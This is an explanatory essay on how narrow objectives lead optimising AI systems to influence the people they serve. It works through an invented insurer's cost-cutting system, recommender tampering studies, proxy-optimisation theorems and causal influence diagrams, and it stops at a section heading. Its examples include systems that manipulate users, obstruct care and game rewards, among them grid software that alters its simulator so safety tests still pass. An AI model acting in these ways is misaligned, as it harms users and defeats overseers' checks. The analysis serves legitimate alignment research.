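# How narrow objectives in deployed optimisers can lead to influence over the humans they serve

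## Optimisers, narrow objectives and influence on people

Many deployed computer systems choose what to show, offer or say to people in order to improve a measured number. A video platform's recommender system picks clips that keep people watching, and developers train chatbots towards answers that raters prefer. Such numbers depend partly on what people believe, want and do, so a system can improve its number by changing these, even if its developers didn't intend it to.

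The problem belongs to AI alignment, the field that works on making AI systems act as people want. Most alignment methods treat a person's preferences as fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) argues that this assumption may lead developers to inadvertently reward AI systems for shifting users' preferences in ways the users do not want. Philosophers and behavioural scientists have been interested for longer in the related question of how to tell acceptable influence from unacceptable influence.

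### The care-cost system

In an invented example, a health insurer runs software it calls the care-cost system. The software's only information about members comes from the insurer's records: the bills that clinics send, the prescriptions that members collect and the messages they open. If a member's pain gets worse and she tells only her sister, the software has no record of it.

The software can send a member a message or offer her a programme, such as twelve weeks of physiotherapy or a telephone coach for diabetes. It can also require her doctor to submit a form and wait for approval before the plan will pay for a scan or an operation. The plan judges these actions only by its spending per member, and lower is better.

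That number is a narrow objective, meaning a score that counts only some of the things its owners and users care about. The plan's managers care about spending, but most of them also care whether members can walk. A member's ability to walk affects the score only when it affects a bill.

For example, one plan member, Ruth, is 58 and has a worn knee. Her surgeon has recommended a replacement, which is expensive. Whether the plan pays for it this year depends largely on whether she still wants the operation after reading about it, whom she trusts, and whether she follows up when the paperwork stalls.

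### What counts as an optimiser

An optimiser, in the broad sense, is a system that chooses actions because they raise a measured score, or one that its makers kept because its actions raised such a score. For a measure to be minimised, a lower number counts as a higher score. This definition covers quite different kinds of engineered systems.

The plan could build a planner, a program that predicts each member's spending after each possible action and takes the action with the lowest prediction. It could instead train a policy, a rule that turns what the software observes into an action. During training, the software tries messages on members, records their spending afterwards, and shifts towards the messages followed by lower spending. The finished policy may not contain a forecast. Or the plan could write ordinary templates and run A/B tests, in which random groups of members receive different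 versions and the staff keep the one followed by lower spending.

Learning systems of this kind have already sent messages to real patients. *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence* reports on a trial in which an algorithm chose a daily text for each patient from a set of 128. The texts varied in five ways, including whether they stressed the benefits of taking the medicine or the consequences of not taking it, and whether they mentioned the patient's adherence over the past week. Electronic pill bottles measured each patient's daily adherence on a scale from 0 to 1, and the algorithm adapted its choices to maximise total reward over time.

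All of these designs can work without any part of them wanting anything. The research group Dovetail notes that the field's terminology has not settled, and it treats agents, which are "trying" to bring changes about, as one type of optimisation process. *The ground of optimization* defines an optimising system by its behaviour, as one that tends towards a small set of target states from a broad range of starting points and keeps doing so when disturbed. That definition includes both the optimiser and what it changes in the same system, so Ruth and the other members would be as much a part of it as the software.

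*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) defines an optimiser more narrowly, as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective the system itself represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. By this standard the planner is an optimiser and the templates are not. The trained policy may or may not be one, depending on what training produced.

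The narrow sense matters for predicting what a trained network will do in new circumstances, but the wide sense is better for questions about influence. If a certain wording leads Ruth to put off her operation, she puts it off whether a planner predicted that effect or an A/B test happened to find it.

### Influence, and what to measure it against

A system influences people when what they believe, want or do differs from what it would have been without the system. Suppose Ruth cancels her operation a week after a message from the plan. If her knee was improving and she would have cancelled anyway, the message did not influence that decision. But if her resolve would have grown every month and the messages kept it where it was, the system has influenced her, even though she appears unchanged.

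Carroll and colleagues define influence relative to an inaction baseline, which is how the person would have developed had the system done nothing, and they also give a formal version in terms of probabilities. Nobody can observe this baseline for Ruth alone, but a plan can estimate it for a group by leaving a random sample of members alone and comparing them with the rest.

The baseline of inaction is clearer for some actions than for others. For messages, it means sending none. For a surgeon's request, it could mean that the plan pays or that the request sits in a queue. Someone has to decide which counts as inaction, and that decision determines whether a three-month delay counts as influence.

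Wording raises a similar difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out in its 2026 revision that a physician has to describe an operation by its survival rate or its fatality rate, or at least put one of them first. Some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more often when they hear of 90% survival than when they hear of 10% fatality. Some defenders of such framing conclude that choosing a wording on purpose cannot be manipulative, because no wording is neutral. The entry replies with the example of a man on a packed subway train who is bound to bump into somebody and uses the crush to knock a rival for a job out of the door. The fact that he had to bump into someone does not excuse pushing his rival. This reply seems right, and it bears directly on a system that tries dozens of framings and settles on the one that lowers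 spending.

### Six ways to influence a member

The care-cost system could save the price of Ruth's operation by very different means.

| Means | How it works | What the care-cost system does |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | Supplies true facts and leaves the weighing to her | Sends her a list of what she would pay at each nearby hospital |
| Persuading | Argues openly for one course | Gives the case for trying physiotherapy first, with the evidence against it, and mentions that the plan would save money |
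| Nudging | Arranges the choice without closing anything off | Puts physiotherapy at the top of her options page and surgery just below |
| Manipulating | Deceives her or bypasses her judgement | Tells her that most members like her regret the operation, when the plan has no such figures |
| Coercing | Threatens a cost so as to leave her no acceptable alternative | Warns that the plan will stop paying for her painkillers unless she withdraws the request |
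| Obstructing | Makes a choice slower or harder than it needs to be | Demands a third form from her surgeon, by fax |

The boundary of persuasion is fairly clear. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes rational persuasion as open about its goals, and as successful only if the evidence survives the person's own scrutiny. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), which concerns AI agents that influence one another, associates coercion with threatening and imposing costs, while *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) associates it with restricting a person's acceptable alternatives. The warning about painkillers fits both descriptions of coercion.

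Behavioural scientists call obstruction "sludge". Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, describe its common mechanism as friction, which slows a behaviour down or complicates it needlessly, to the benefit of whoever designed the process. This third kind of influence doesn't change Ruth's beliefs about her knee. Like a threat, it affects her options, but it contains no threat that she could recognise and complain about, and the plan can defend each required form separately as a reasonable check. An account of influence that considers only messages can therefore easily overlook obstruction.

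Manipulation is the category whose definition is contested. The working definition above, influence that deceives people or bypasses their judgement, is close to how people who write about AI commonly use the word. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for example, describes manipulation as influence in pursuit of a goal without the person's full awareness or understanding. Philosophers have not agreed on a definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups their accounts by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing or undermining reason, as trickery or as pressure, and notes that some philosophers doubt any definition will work.

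The disagreement affects which practical cases count as manipulation. Suppose the care-cost system messages Ruth every morning for six weeks to offer her physiotherapy, until she accepts to make the messages stop. The messages contain nothing false and their purpose is obvious, so they count as manipulation if the term covers pressure short of coercion, of which nagging is a standard example, but not if it means hidden influence. The case is borderline under the working definition, which may be tolerable. The entry reports the philosopher Anne Barnhill's suggestion that applied ethics often needs an agreed definition less than a clear statement of which feature of an influence prompted the charge of manipulation, and whether that feature is objectionable.

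### Four marks of manipulation

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan, Ashton and Krueger, 2023) analyses manipulation in terms of incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to influence people if influencing them would raise its score. The incentive depends only on the score and the world, so it exists even if the system never finds or uses the opportunity. From the day the plan switches it on, the care-cost system has an incentive to make Ruth doubt her surgeon.

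Intent concerns how the behaviour comes about. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which proposes definitions for European law, treats a system as having intent if an observer can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This does not require human-like thought. The test is meant to distinguish a systematic pattern from a fluke, such as a badly worded letter that misleads a few members by chance.

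Covertness is the extent to which people fail to notice or understand what is influencing them. Some researchers treat it as central to manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective that the user cannot see. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* accepts covertness as a good proxy but warns that relying on it backfires in some cases. Ruth's six weeks of morning messages look like such a case.

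Harm does not fully explain why manipulation is wrong, because manipulation sometimes leaves people better off and they may still object to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that merely showing that paternalistic nudges help people does not settle the argument over them.

These marks can occur separately, even in an ordinary letter. Suppose the plan tests forty versions of the letter that acknowledges a request for surgery. The version that lowers spending most begins "Your request has not yet been approved." This is true, but many members take it for a refusal and stop pursuing the request. The staff keep this version because of the spending figures, without ever working out why it lowers spending.

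There is clearly an incentive. The influence is covert, since members do not realise that the choice of wording led them to give up. It also causes harm, at least to those who, like Ruth, spend another year in pain. Intent is much harder to find. The staff did not plan the misunderstanding, and neither the template nor the test, which only compares averages, can plan anything. The testing process as a whole does search for effects on spending, but calling that planning stretches the word a good deal.

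The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses almost the same case, an algorithm that tests variations of an interface and keeps those that increase some target behaviour. One answer is that manipulation needs no intent. Another is that it does, so the algorithm does not manipulate anyone, or does so only in a looser sense. The entry also considers blaming the designer for taking too little care to keep the product from working manipulatively. There is a good case for applying this last answer to the health plan, which chose the score, ran the test and did not ask why the winning letter won. No one needs to have intended harm; *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* warns that routine and legally permissible design choices can create hidden influence.

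In the opposite case, a planner predicts that Ruth will take her blood-pressure tablets more regularly if a message exaggerates the danger of missing one. It sends the message, she takes the tablets, and her health improves. Incentive, intent and covertness are all present, but harm is not. Many people would still resent the message if they found out it was exaggerated. A review that checked only for harm would miss this problem, just as a review that checked only for intent would miss the problem with the letter.

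### Influence that people would accept

Influence is not bad in itself. A text at eight in the morning reminding Ruth to take her tablet is influence by the definition above, since she would forget more often without it, but she may well have asked for it. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about educational assistants and therapy chatbots, where beneficial influence may be the main reason to have the system. They also note that the way people develop when left alone need not be ideal, so a departure from the inaction baseline is not a sign of wrongdoing. The care-cost system might itself send the reminder if strokes cost the plan more than tablets do, in which case the narrow objective and Ruth's own wishes would favour the same action.

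This reminder differs from the letter about the request partly in how it changes a person. Franklin and colleagues distinguish preference change in general from permissible preference change and from manipulation, and observe that people have preferences about how their preferences are formed. Ruth might be content to favour physiotherapy after reading a fair comparison, but furious to learn that a misleading letter had led her to the same preference.

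Whether a person accepts an influence can also depend on when she is asked. Carroll and colleagues imagine a woman, Alice, who tells her AI assistant to help her eat more healthily. The assistant's training rewarded her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than urging her to keep to good habits. So it soothes her, and she ends up eating badly and feeling fine about it. She approves of what happened, though she might have been horrified by the prospect at the start. Her satisfaction afterwards is weak evidence of acceptance, because the influence may have produced it. But judging the influence only by her earlier preferences would count against a good teacher or therapist, who also changes what people want.

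A test of whether people would accept influence must therefore cover its means as well as its result, and their views beforehand as well as afterwards. The care-cost system then leads to a question that applies equally to recommender systems and chatbots: under what conditions does a narrow objective produce influence that people would not accept?

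## How an incomplete objective makes behaviour a means of scoring

The care-cost system's score is spending per member. What a member costs in a year depends on how often she is ill, whether she goes to a doctor, whether the plan agrees to pay and what the treatment costs. A simple formula multiplies these together:

yearly cost per member = need × chance of seeking care × chance of approval × price

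Need is the number of episodes of illness or injury in a year for which care might help. Suppose the average member has 4 such episodes, seeks care for 75% of them and gets approval for 90% of her requests, and the plan pays $500 for each approved request. She then costs the plan 4 × 0.75 × 0.9 × $500 = $1,350 a year.

The formula multiplies its factors, so a 10% cut in any one of them saves the same $135, but the consequences for the member differ considerably depending on which one is cut.

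| What falls by 10% | New value | Yearly cost | Episodes without care sought | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | $1,350 | 1.0 | 0.30 |
| Need | 3.6 episodes | $1,215 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Care-seeking | 67.5% | $1,215 | 1.3 | 0.27 |
| Approval | 81% | $1,215 | 1.0 | 0.57 |
| Price | $450 | $1,215 | 1.0 | 0.30 |

Members who need less care are ill less often, but members who only seek less care are ill as often as before, and each has an average of 0.3 more episodes a year that no doctor sees. In a plan with 100,000 members, that is 30,000 more unseen episodes a year.

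The plan also has to pay for whatever produces the cut. Suppose an exercise programme would reduce need by 10% at a cost of $60 per member, while a series of messages saying that most aches clear up without a visit would reduce care-seeking by 10% at a cost of $5 per member. After these costs, the programme saves $75 per member and the messages save $130, so a system that minimises spending sends the messages. The programme would have to reduce need by about 14% to save as much.

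The formula is crude. Some of the extra 0.3 episodes are colds, which may not need a doctor. Untreated illness can also lead to bigger bills later, but this matters to the system only if its score counts those later years. The score has no term that distinguishes a member who is well from one who is ill and stays at home. Prices make this worse, because each discouraged visit saves whatever it would have cost, so talking Ruth out of a $30,000 knee replacement saves as much as talking sixty members out of a $500 visit each.

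Behaviour also affects the other factors. Need depends partly on whether members take their tablets, approval on whether a surgeon resends the form, and price on which hospital a member picks. A system that can reach members and their doctors can therefore affect every factor in the formula by changing what these people do.

### What happens to the things a score omits

The prices above are invented, but things left out of an objective can be lost in other cases too. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a theorem about when this happens.

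This mathematical model represents the world as a list of attributes, each of which people want more of. For the health plan, these might be money saved, members' mobility and their freedom from pain. Utility, a measure of how good things are overall, rises with every attribute. The machine maximises a proxy, a stand-in for utility that rises with some attributes and is unaffected by the rest. All the attributes draw on shared resources, such as money and staff time, so past some point more of one means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

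When the machine has pushed the proxy as high as it can go, every attribute the proxy omits must be at its floor. If mobility, which the proxy omits, were still above its floor, the machine could give up a little of it and put the shared resource this frees into saving money, which would raise the proxy further.

A state s has L attributes. Utility U(s) and the constraint function C(s) both increase in every attribute, and a state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0. The proxy depends on J of the attributes, with J < L. If optimisation settles at a state s\*, then each attribute k omitted from the proxy is at its minimum value, s\*ₖ = bₖ.

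Their illustration is a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Its score covers only revenue and engagement. Utility is the sum of all four attributes, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. As the system optimises, utility rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. If no attribute can go below zero, the best mix has 5 of each, for a total utility of 20. A system that maximises revenue plus engagement ends with about 7.1 of each and no diversity or well-being, for a total of about 14.

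An attribute at its lowest possible value need not be a disaster, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also ask how large the loss can get. They prove that it can exceed any limit if two conditions hold. The first, called compactness, is that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or worse than any given level. The second is that some omitted attribute has a low enough minimum. Compactness is plausible where returns diminish, so that each further dollar saved adds less while lost mobility continues to do harm.

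### Where the assumptions fail

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth (2026) finds the conditions for this unlimited loss too weak in one way and too strong in another. They are too weak because compactness alone does not guarantee any loss if the floors are high. In his example, people care about happiness x and beauty y, utility is x + y, and the feasible states satisfy 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20 with neither attribute below zero. Optimising a proxy that counts only happiness leads to about x = 4.25 and y = 0. This is a loss for a world that started with 3 of each, but a small gain for one that started with 2 of each.

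The conditions are too strong because compactness excludes every utility function with a lower limit, and proxies can surely fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

Neth proposes a replacement condition, Actual Balance. It holds if some omitted attribute is above its floor today and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today. When the condition holds, maximising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than when they started. The health plan very probably meets it, since members can walk now and no saving on premiums would compensate them if they all lost that ability. The result concerns only the long run. As Neth points out, it gives no rate, so a plan could stop optimising well before any harm appeared.

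The assumption about shared resources, which implies that giving up any attribute frees something for the others, may be the weakest one for health care. It fits the pain that Ruth puts up with at home, because treating it would cost the plan money and leaving it alone costs nothing. It fits high blood pressure less well, because strokes produce bills, so a system that let blood pressure rise could be raising its own costs. Minimising spending therefore tends to preserve the parts of health that show up in bills soon enough to count, but does not protect the rest.

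The theorem also leaves open how the machine lowers an omitted attribute. The machine might close a clinic or persuade members that they don't need one. An incomplete objective leads to influence only if changing people raises the score.

### Three faults of proxies

Writers on AI often group the failures of proxies under Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. This covers at least three separate faults. A proxy may be a poor measure, a system may game the proxy, or a system may raise its score by changing people.

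A measure can be poor before anyone optimises for it. Medical spending, for instance, is a poor measure of illness because people who struggle to get to a doctor have low bills however ill they are. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, defines a reward as misspecified if it does not rank outcomes in the same order as the true objective.

Gaming means raising a score without doing what the score is meant to measure. The care-cost system could game its yearly score by holding December's bills until January. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a real case involving a legal-reasoning model trained on a proxy reward for surface features of its answers. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the smoothed proxy rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed close to zero. In the second half of training, the proxy averaged 1.02 and the true reward 0.03. The survey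 counts something as reward hacking only if the true objective gets worse, so this case is borderline. The model raised its reward by changing its own text, without needing to change anyone's mind.

The remaining fault, raising a proxy by changing people, is the only one that counts as influence. When Ruth reads the messages and withdraws her request, spending falls and the records are accurate. An auditor would find no errors or accounting tricks, and could detect the influence only by comparing what happened with the inaction baseline.

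These faults often occur together. For example, a fall in care-seeking looks like success partly because spending is such a poor measure of health. But the faults need different fixes, and fixing one can make another worse. More detailed billing data might correct some measurement errors, but it would also show more precisely which members a message can deter from seeking care.

### Can designers add what is missing?

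The plan could add the missing terms to the score, and in the worked example this can succeed. The messages save $55 more than the exercise programme, but they result in 0.4 more episodes a year in which the person doesn't seek care (1.3 against 0.9). If the plan charged the system more than $137.50 for each such episode, the programme would score higher than the messages.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) accept that designers can typically patch a failure once they have identified it, and that most reward hacking in the earlier literature was benign. But they argue that nobody can list all the failures in advance. They imagine software that manages an energy grid and is scored on having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the software loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then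 alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. A designer could forbid both tricks after learning of them.

They also prove a lower bound on how much information about people's preferences a safe objective must contain. The bound grows with the information needed to specify one safe outcome, multiplied by roughly the number of safe outcomes the system needs as fallbacks, since many will turn out to be unattainable. For complex software, they suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that the system might need millions or billions of fallbacks.

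The basic proof assumes that knowing how people value one outcome reveals nothing about how they value any other. This is far from true of patients, since a designer who knows that people dislike knee pain can make a good guess about hip pain. Marklund and colleagues therefore extend the proof to groups of similar outcomes, assuming perfect guesses within each group, and argue that the requirement remains enormous. The extended proof still assumes that knowing how people value the outcomes in one group reveals nothing about the other groups. The theorem gives some support to the claim that designers will miss things, but its figures deserve little weight.

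For the care-cost system, a more immediate problem is that some omissions are known but unmeasured. If a member never seeks care for an episode, there is no record of it, so the plan can't apply the $137.50 charge. Surveying members would help, but Ruth's answers would depend on what she had come to believe about her knee. After weeks of messages about aches that clear up by themselves, she might not report an episode.

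The weights also matter. With a charge of only $100 for each episode without care, the messages still score higher than the programme, at $100 against $85. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that include every attribute people care about but trade them off at different rates than people would. In one example, a system runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Some scores that rise with both are highest when the restaurant serves as many meals as it can and customers are not satisfied at all. The paper proves that such scores exist but does not show that training is likely to produce them. Its model also guarantees that the system ends at a point where no attribute can increase without another decreasing, which is not guaranteed when the score leaves attributes out.

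Adding terms to the objective can introduce new faults. Suppose the plan gives the system credit for each physiotherapy session because sessions help members recover. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses this kind of mistake. Its central example attaches a small reward to an intermediate step, and the highest-scoring policy then stays at that step permanently. Similarly, the plan could end up with members who attend physiotherapy indefinitely.

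*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) goes further and argues that misspecification is inevitable in practice, because nobody can express the true goal mathematically. Designers can still improve a score over time, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that repeated updates to it can keep raising utility in their model, provided that the machine wastes nothing, moves slowly enough for people to react, and always works on the attributes that currently matter most. Neth replies that choosing those attributes requires measuring everything people value, and that people use proxies because they cannot do this. Updates can therefore correct omissions that someone has noticed and can measure. Influence is often not one of these, because a person who has been talked out of a complaint doesn't make it.

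### When a narrow objective is harmless

Most narrow objectives in everyday use do little damage, partly because they are optimised only weakly. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, even a little information about what people want is enough to construct a proxy that, if optimised gently, gives better results than a system with no such information. They call this Goldilocks' law. It guarantees that a suitable level of optimisation exists but does not identify it, and *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that nobody can find in advance the point at which further optimisation starts to make results worse. For the health plan, gentle optimisation might mean comparing two carefully written letters once a year, whereas a test of forty versions would be more likely to include one that members misread.

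Giving the software only a few possible actions also helps. If it can only choose when to send an approved reminder, the worst it can do is send it at an annoying hour. It may still influence members, but it cannot tell them anything false or make a form longer.

The safest arrangement is one in which the software cannot raise its score by influencing people. Software that only negotiates the bulk price of bandages, for example, has no incentive to influence members, though it could still do harm by buying bad bandages.

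Such a route can be hard to spot from the list of actions. Suppose the plan's software can choose which hospitals to pay for but can't contact members, and it drops the local hospital for a cheaper one sixty miles away. Ruth can't drive that far with her knee, so she gives up on the operation. The plan pays less for members who make the journey and nothing for those who stay at home.

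## When a system gains by changing people

A route like the one through the distant hospital is easier to find in a diagram of causes and effects, usually a causal influence diagram. Influence diagrams were first used to help people make decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses them to predict the behaviour of systems trained to maximise a score.

A causal influence diagram has three kinds of node. A decision node, drawn as a square, represents something the system chooses. A chance node, drawn as a circle, represents a state of the world, such as the weather or a person's opinion (Everitt and colleagues call these structure nodes). A utility node, drawn as a diamond, represents the score. An arrow into a chance or utility node means that its value may depend directly on the node where the arrow starts. An arrow into a decision node means that the system knows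 the value of the node where the arrow starts when it chooses. The arrows never form a loop, so showing that posts change opinions and opinions change later posts requires separate nodes for each point in time.

Leaving an arrow out is a stronger claim than putting one in, because a missing arrow rules out a direct effect, while an arrow allows for an effect of any size.

### The path criterion

Everitt and colleagues use these diagrams to define an instrumental control incentive, which a system has when controlling some variable X is a means to a higher score. Imagine that the system's decision could act on X alone, while everything else stayed as it was. If the choice of decision would still make a difference to the expected score, there is an incentive to control X. In symbols, the incentive exists if, for every optimal way of choosing,

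E[U(X(d)) | o] ≠ E[U | o]

Here o is what the system observes, U is the score, and X(d) is the value X would take under an alternative decision d. U(X(d)) is what the score would be if X took that value and nothing else changed.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it has a directed path, one that follows the arrows forwards, from the decision through X to the utility. A reader can therefore check whether a diagram allows the incentive by tracing its arrows, without calculating anything.

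Both halves of the path are necessary: the decision must affect something, and that thing must affect spending. An icy winter raises the health plan's spending, because members fall and break their wrists, but no message or form changes the weather. Daily messages may well annoy Ruth, but if annoyed members cost the plan exactly as much as contented ones, the system gains nothing by annoying her. An earlier version of the theory, *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), has a school example in which, under the criterion, there are incentives to control class attendance and test results but none to control whether students fall ill.

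The system may still annoy every member it writes to, because the criterion covers only influence that serves the score, not side effects, however regular they are. The criterion also bears on intent. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) formally defines intention and proves that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if the same kind of path runs through that outcome. If a correct diagram has no such path through a member's beliefs, the system has no incentive to change those beliefs and, on that definition, cannot intend to.

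### Posts, opinions and clicks

The main example in *Agent Incentives* is a system that recommends posts and is scored on the clicks they get. Its designers want it to recommend posts that suit each user's interests, but not polarising posts that make the user's clicks more predictable.

The system chooses posts using a model of the user's original opinions, and the posts then influence those opinions. Two paths lead from the system's decision to its score. One goes directly from posts to clicks, since people click on what already interests them. The other goes from posts to influenced opinions to clicks, and it satisfies the criterion. Everitt and colleagues suggest that a more emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, in which case posts that stir up strong feelings would raise the score. The system has no incentive to change the original opinions, because its posts can't affect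 what the user thought before seeing them.

The proposed repair is to score the system on predicted clicks instead of real ones. A separately trained model predicts how many clicks each post would get from the user as she originally was, so changing her opinions no longer affects the score. The system still has an incentive to raise predicted clicks, so it continues to pick posts that the original user would like.

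Whether the repair works depends on the data used to train the click model. *Discovering Agents* (2022) points out that developers commonly train such models on past users' clicks. Those users had already seen recommended posts and reacted to them. If people reacted differently, the click model would be different, and so would the system's choices. The system would then be adapting to how its posts influence people, although the repaired diagram shows no path through their opinions. A health plan could make the same mistake by training a spending model on members who had received discouraging messages. The model would predict low spending after such messages, so the software would send more of them.

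Everitt and colleagues had partly anticipated this problem. They require the model to predict what the original user would click, and suggest training it on posts offered one at a time. But the same diagram fits both the safe and unsafe versions. *Discovering Agents* concludes that such diagrams are reliable only when the rules that determine the other variables do not depend on one another or on the system's decision rule.

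A diagram can also hide an incentive if it divides the system wrongly. Some learning systems have two parts, a critic that predicts the reward for each action and an actor that uses those predictions to choose actions. If a modeller treats only the critic as making decisions, the path from its predictions to its accuracy score does not pass through the outside world, so the modeller will find no incentive to influence the world. But the two parts together do act on the world to get reward, and drawing them as one agent reveals the incentive.

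*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) raises a more practical objection to the repair. People's interests also change without the system's influence. If a user took up politics unprompted, a system that still relied on a model of her old interests would serve her poorly. Updating the model from her behaviour would solve this, but her behaviour also reflects what the system has shown her.

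Even if the repair worked perfectly, the posts could still change opinions as a side effect. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* distinguishes removing an incentive from hiding it. One way to remove an incentive is to restrict what the system can affect. Optimising as if the system's outputs had no effect on some part of the user only hides the incentive, and the repair seems closer to this.

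### Two paths through a member

For the care-cost system, the decision node is the message, programme or approval step that the software chooses for a member. The utility node is her yearly spending, where less is better. Three chance nodes represent her health, her willingness to seek care and the visits she makes. Arrows lead from the decision to health and willingness, from each of these to visits, and from visits to spending.

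The exercise programme works along the path through health, and the message about aches that clear up by themselves works along the one through willingness. The criterion finds an incentive on both variables but cannot rank them, because the arrows look the same. People must decide which of the two is acceptable.

To copy the recommender's repair, the plan would have to score the system on what a member would cost with her new state of health but her original willingness to seek care. This is a path-specific objective, which counts effects along some paths and not others. The plan would need to know her new state of health, which it can't learn from its bills if she has stopped seeking care. It would have to use a measure of health that doesn't depend on her asking for care, such as a check-up for a random sample of members.

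### What the arrows leave out

A diagram allows an incentive if at least one set of numbers compatible with its arrows would produce it. Other numbers might make the incentive negligible. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not help to compare the strength of incentives, and that the modeller must already know the causal relationships.

A system with an incentive to change people will not necessarily act on it. Kasirzadeh and Evans use "user tampering" to mean a recommender's strategic influence on its users' opinions. They call tampering "learnable" if the system could raise its reward by changing a user's interests. The system "exploits" it if, in some situation, it recommends something it would not have recommended had it been trained the same way in a world where recommendations did not affect interests. Learnability is necessary for exploitation but does not guarantee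 it.

The experiment used five simulated users, from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. In each episode the system made 30 recommendations, each from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. Articles from the opposing side made a user more attached to her own side, a simplified version of an effect reported in research on social media. The system learned by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action by trial and error. With the two left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the episode finding out what they liked. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked but which made them keener on the left-wing articles it could recommend later. It tampered with the preferences of every user except the centrist.

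Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into the simulation, so the result is not evidence that real users respond this way. It does show that an ordinary learning method can learn to change people's opinions when it is able to and doing so increases its reward. The same diagram describes all five simulated users, but the system exploited only four of them and not the centrist.

### Measuring power over people

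The size of an incentive depends partly on how far a system can move people. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure of this, meant originally for competition law. A firm's performative power is the largest average change it could cause in a group of people by choosing some other action open to it:

P = max over actions f of the average over people u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

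Here z(u) is the recorded outcome for person u as things stand, such as clicks, visits to a doctor or hours of video. z_f(u) is what that outcome would be if the firm took action f, and dist is a measure of the distance between the two. Strictly, P is a supremum, since there may be no largest value.

In the health plan's figures, the discouraging messages lower the average member's visits from 3 a year to 2.7. If every member's visits fall by the same amount, the plan's power over visits is at least 0.3 a year, and it could be higher because the plan might have other actions with larger effects. Opposite changes don't cancel out when distances are averaged. If a message raised visits by 0.3 a year for half the members and lowered them by 0.3 for the other half, total visits would stay the same, but the average distance would still be 0.3.

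The exercise programme lowers visits by the same amount, so on this outcome it shows as much power as the messages. The number of episodes for which a member seeks no care distinguishes the two, because the messages raise it and the programme lowers it. Hardt and colleagues stress that power and harm are different concepts, and that inferring one from the other takes further argument. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey, also recommends rating a deployed model separately on how strongly it changes its own data and on how much the change matters. A letter that stops one member in a thousand from having a necessary operation would rate low on strength and high on impact.

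Hardt and colleagues also study what affects this power, using a simple model in which people alter their own features to get a favourable decision from a firm. The firm has the most power when it can tailor its decisions to each individual. Its power shrinks as people's outside options improve, and under the model's assumptions, competition between two firms offering perfect substitutes can reduce it to zero. The model fits a surgeon who rewords a request to satisfy the plan's approval rule better than it fits Ruth, who never set out to adapt to anything. The point about outside options probably still applies, though, because a member who can't change plans until January has to put up with much more than one who can leave tomorrow.

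### Predicting people and steering them

A firm with a predictive model can improve its results by learning more about people as they are, or by changing them into people who suit the model better. A video platform, for example, could get better at guessing what its viewers like, or it could train them into habits that are easier to guess and to sell advertising against. Hardt and colleagues separate the two by splitting up the loss, or error, of a new model θ that replaces an old model φ:

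loss of θ once deployed = R(φ, θ) + [R(θ, θ) − R(φ, θ)]

R(φ, θ) is the loss of the new model on people as they behaved under the old one. The term in brackets is the further change in loss caused by people's response to the new model. A firm that trains on historical data reduces only the first term, which is learning. A firm that chooses its model by running it on live users and comparing the results reduces the sum of both terms, which allows steering. By this standard, the staff who tested forty versions of a letter were selecting for steering, whether or not they meant to.

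The same split applies to scores other than predictive accuracy. Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm that only learns has a loss at most 4LP higher than it would have with the best possible steering, where P is the firm's performative power and L is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the outcome. If P is close to zero, the firm can gain almost nothing by steering.

The bound is loose. At the plan's flat price of $500 and an approval rate of 90%, each visit that a member seeks costs the plan $450 on average. If no available action could change visits by more than 0.3 per member, the theorem caps the gain from steering at 4 × $450 × 0.3 = $540 a year, but the discouraging messages save only $135 before their own cost. A high estimate of power therefore shows only that there is room for steering, though a low one can give some reassurance.

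### A measurement on search engines

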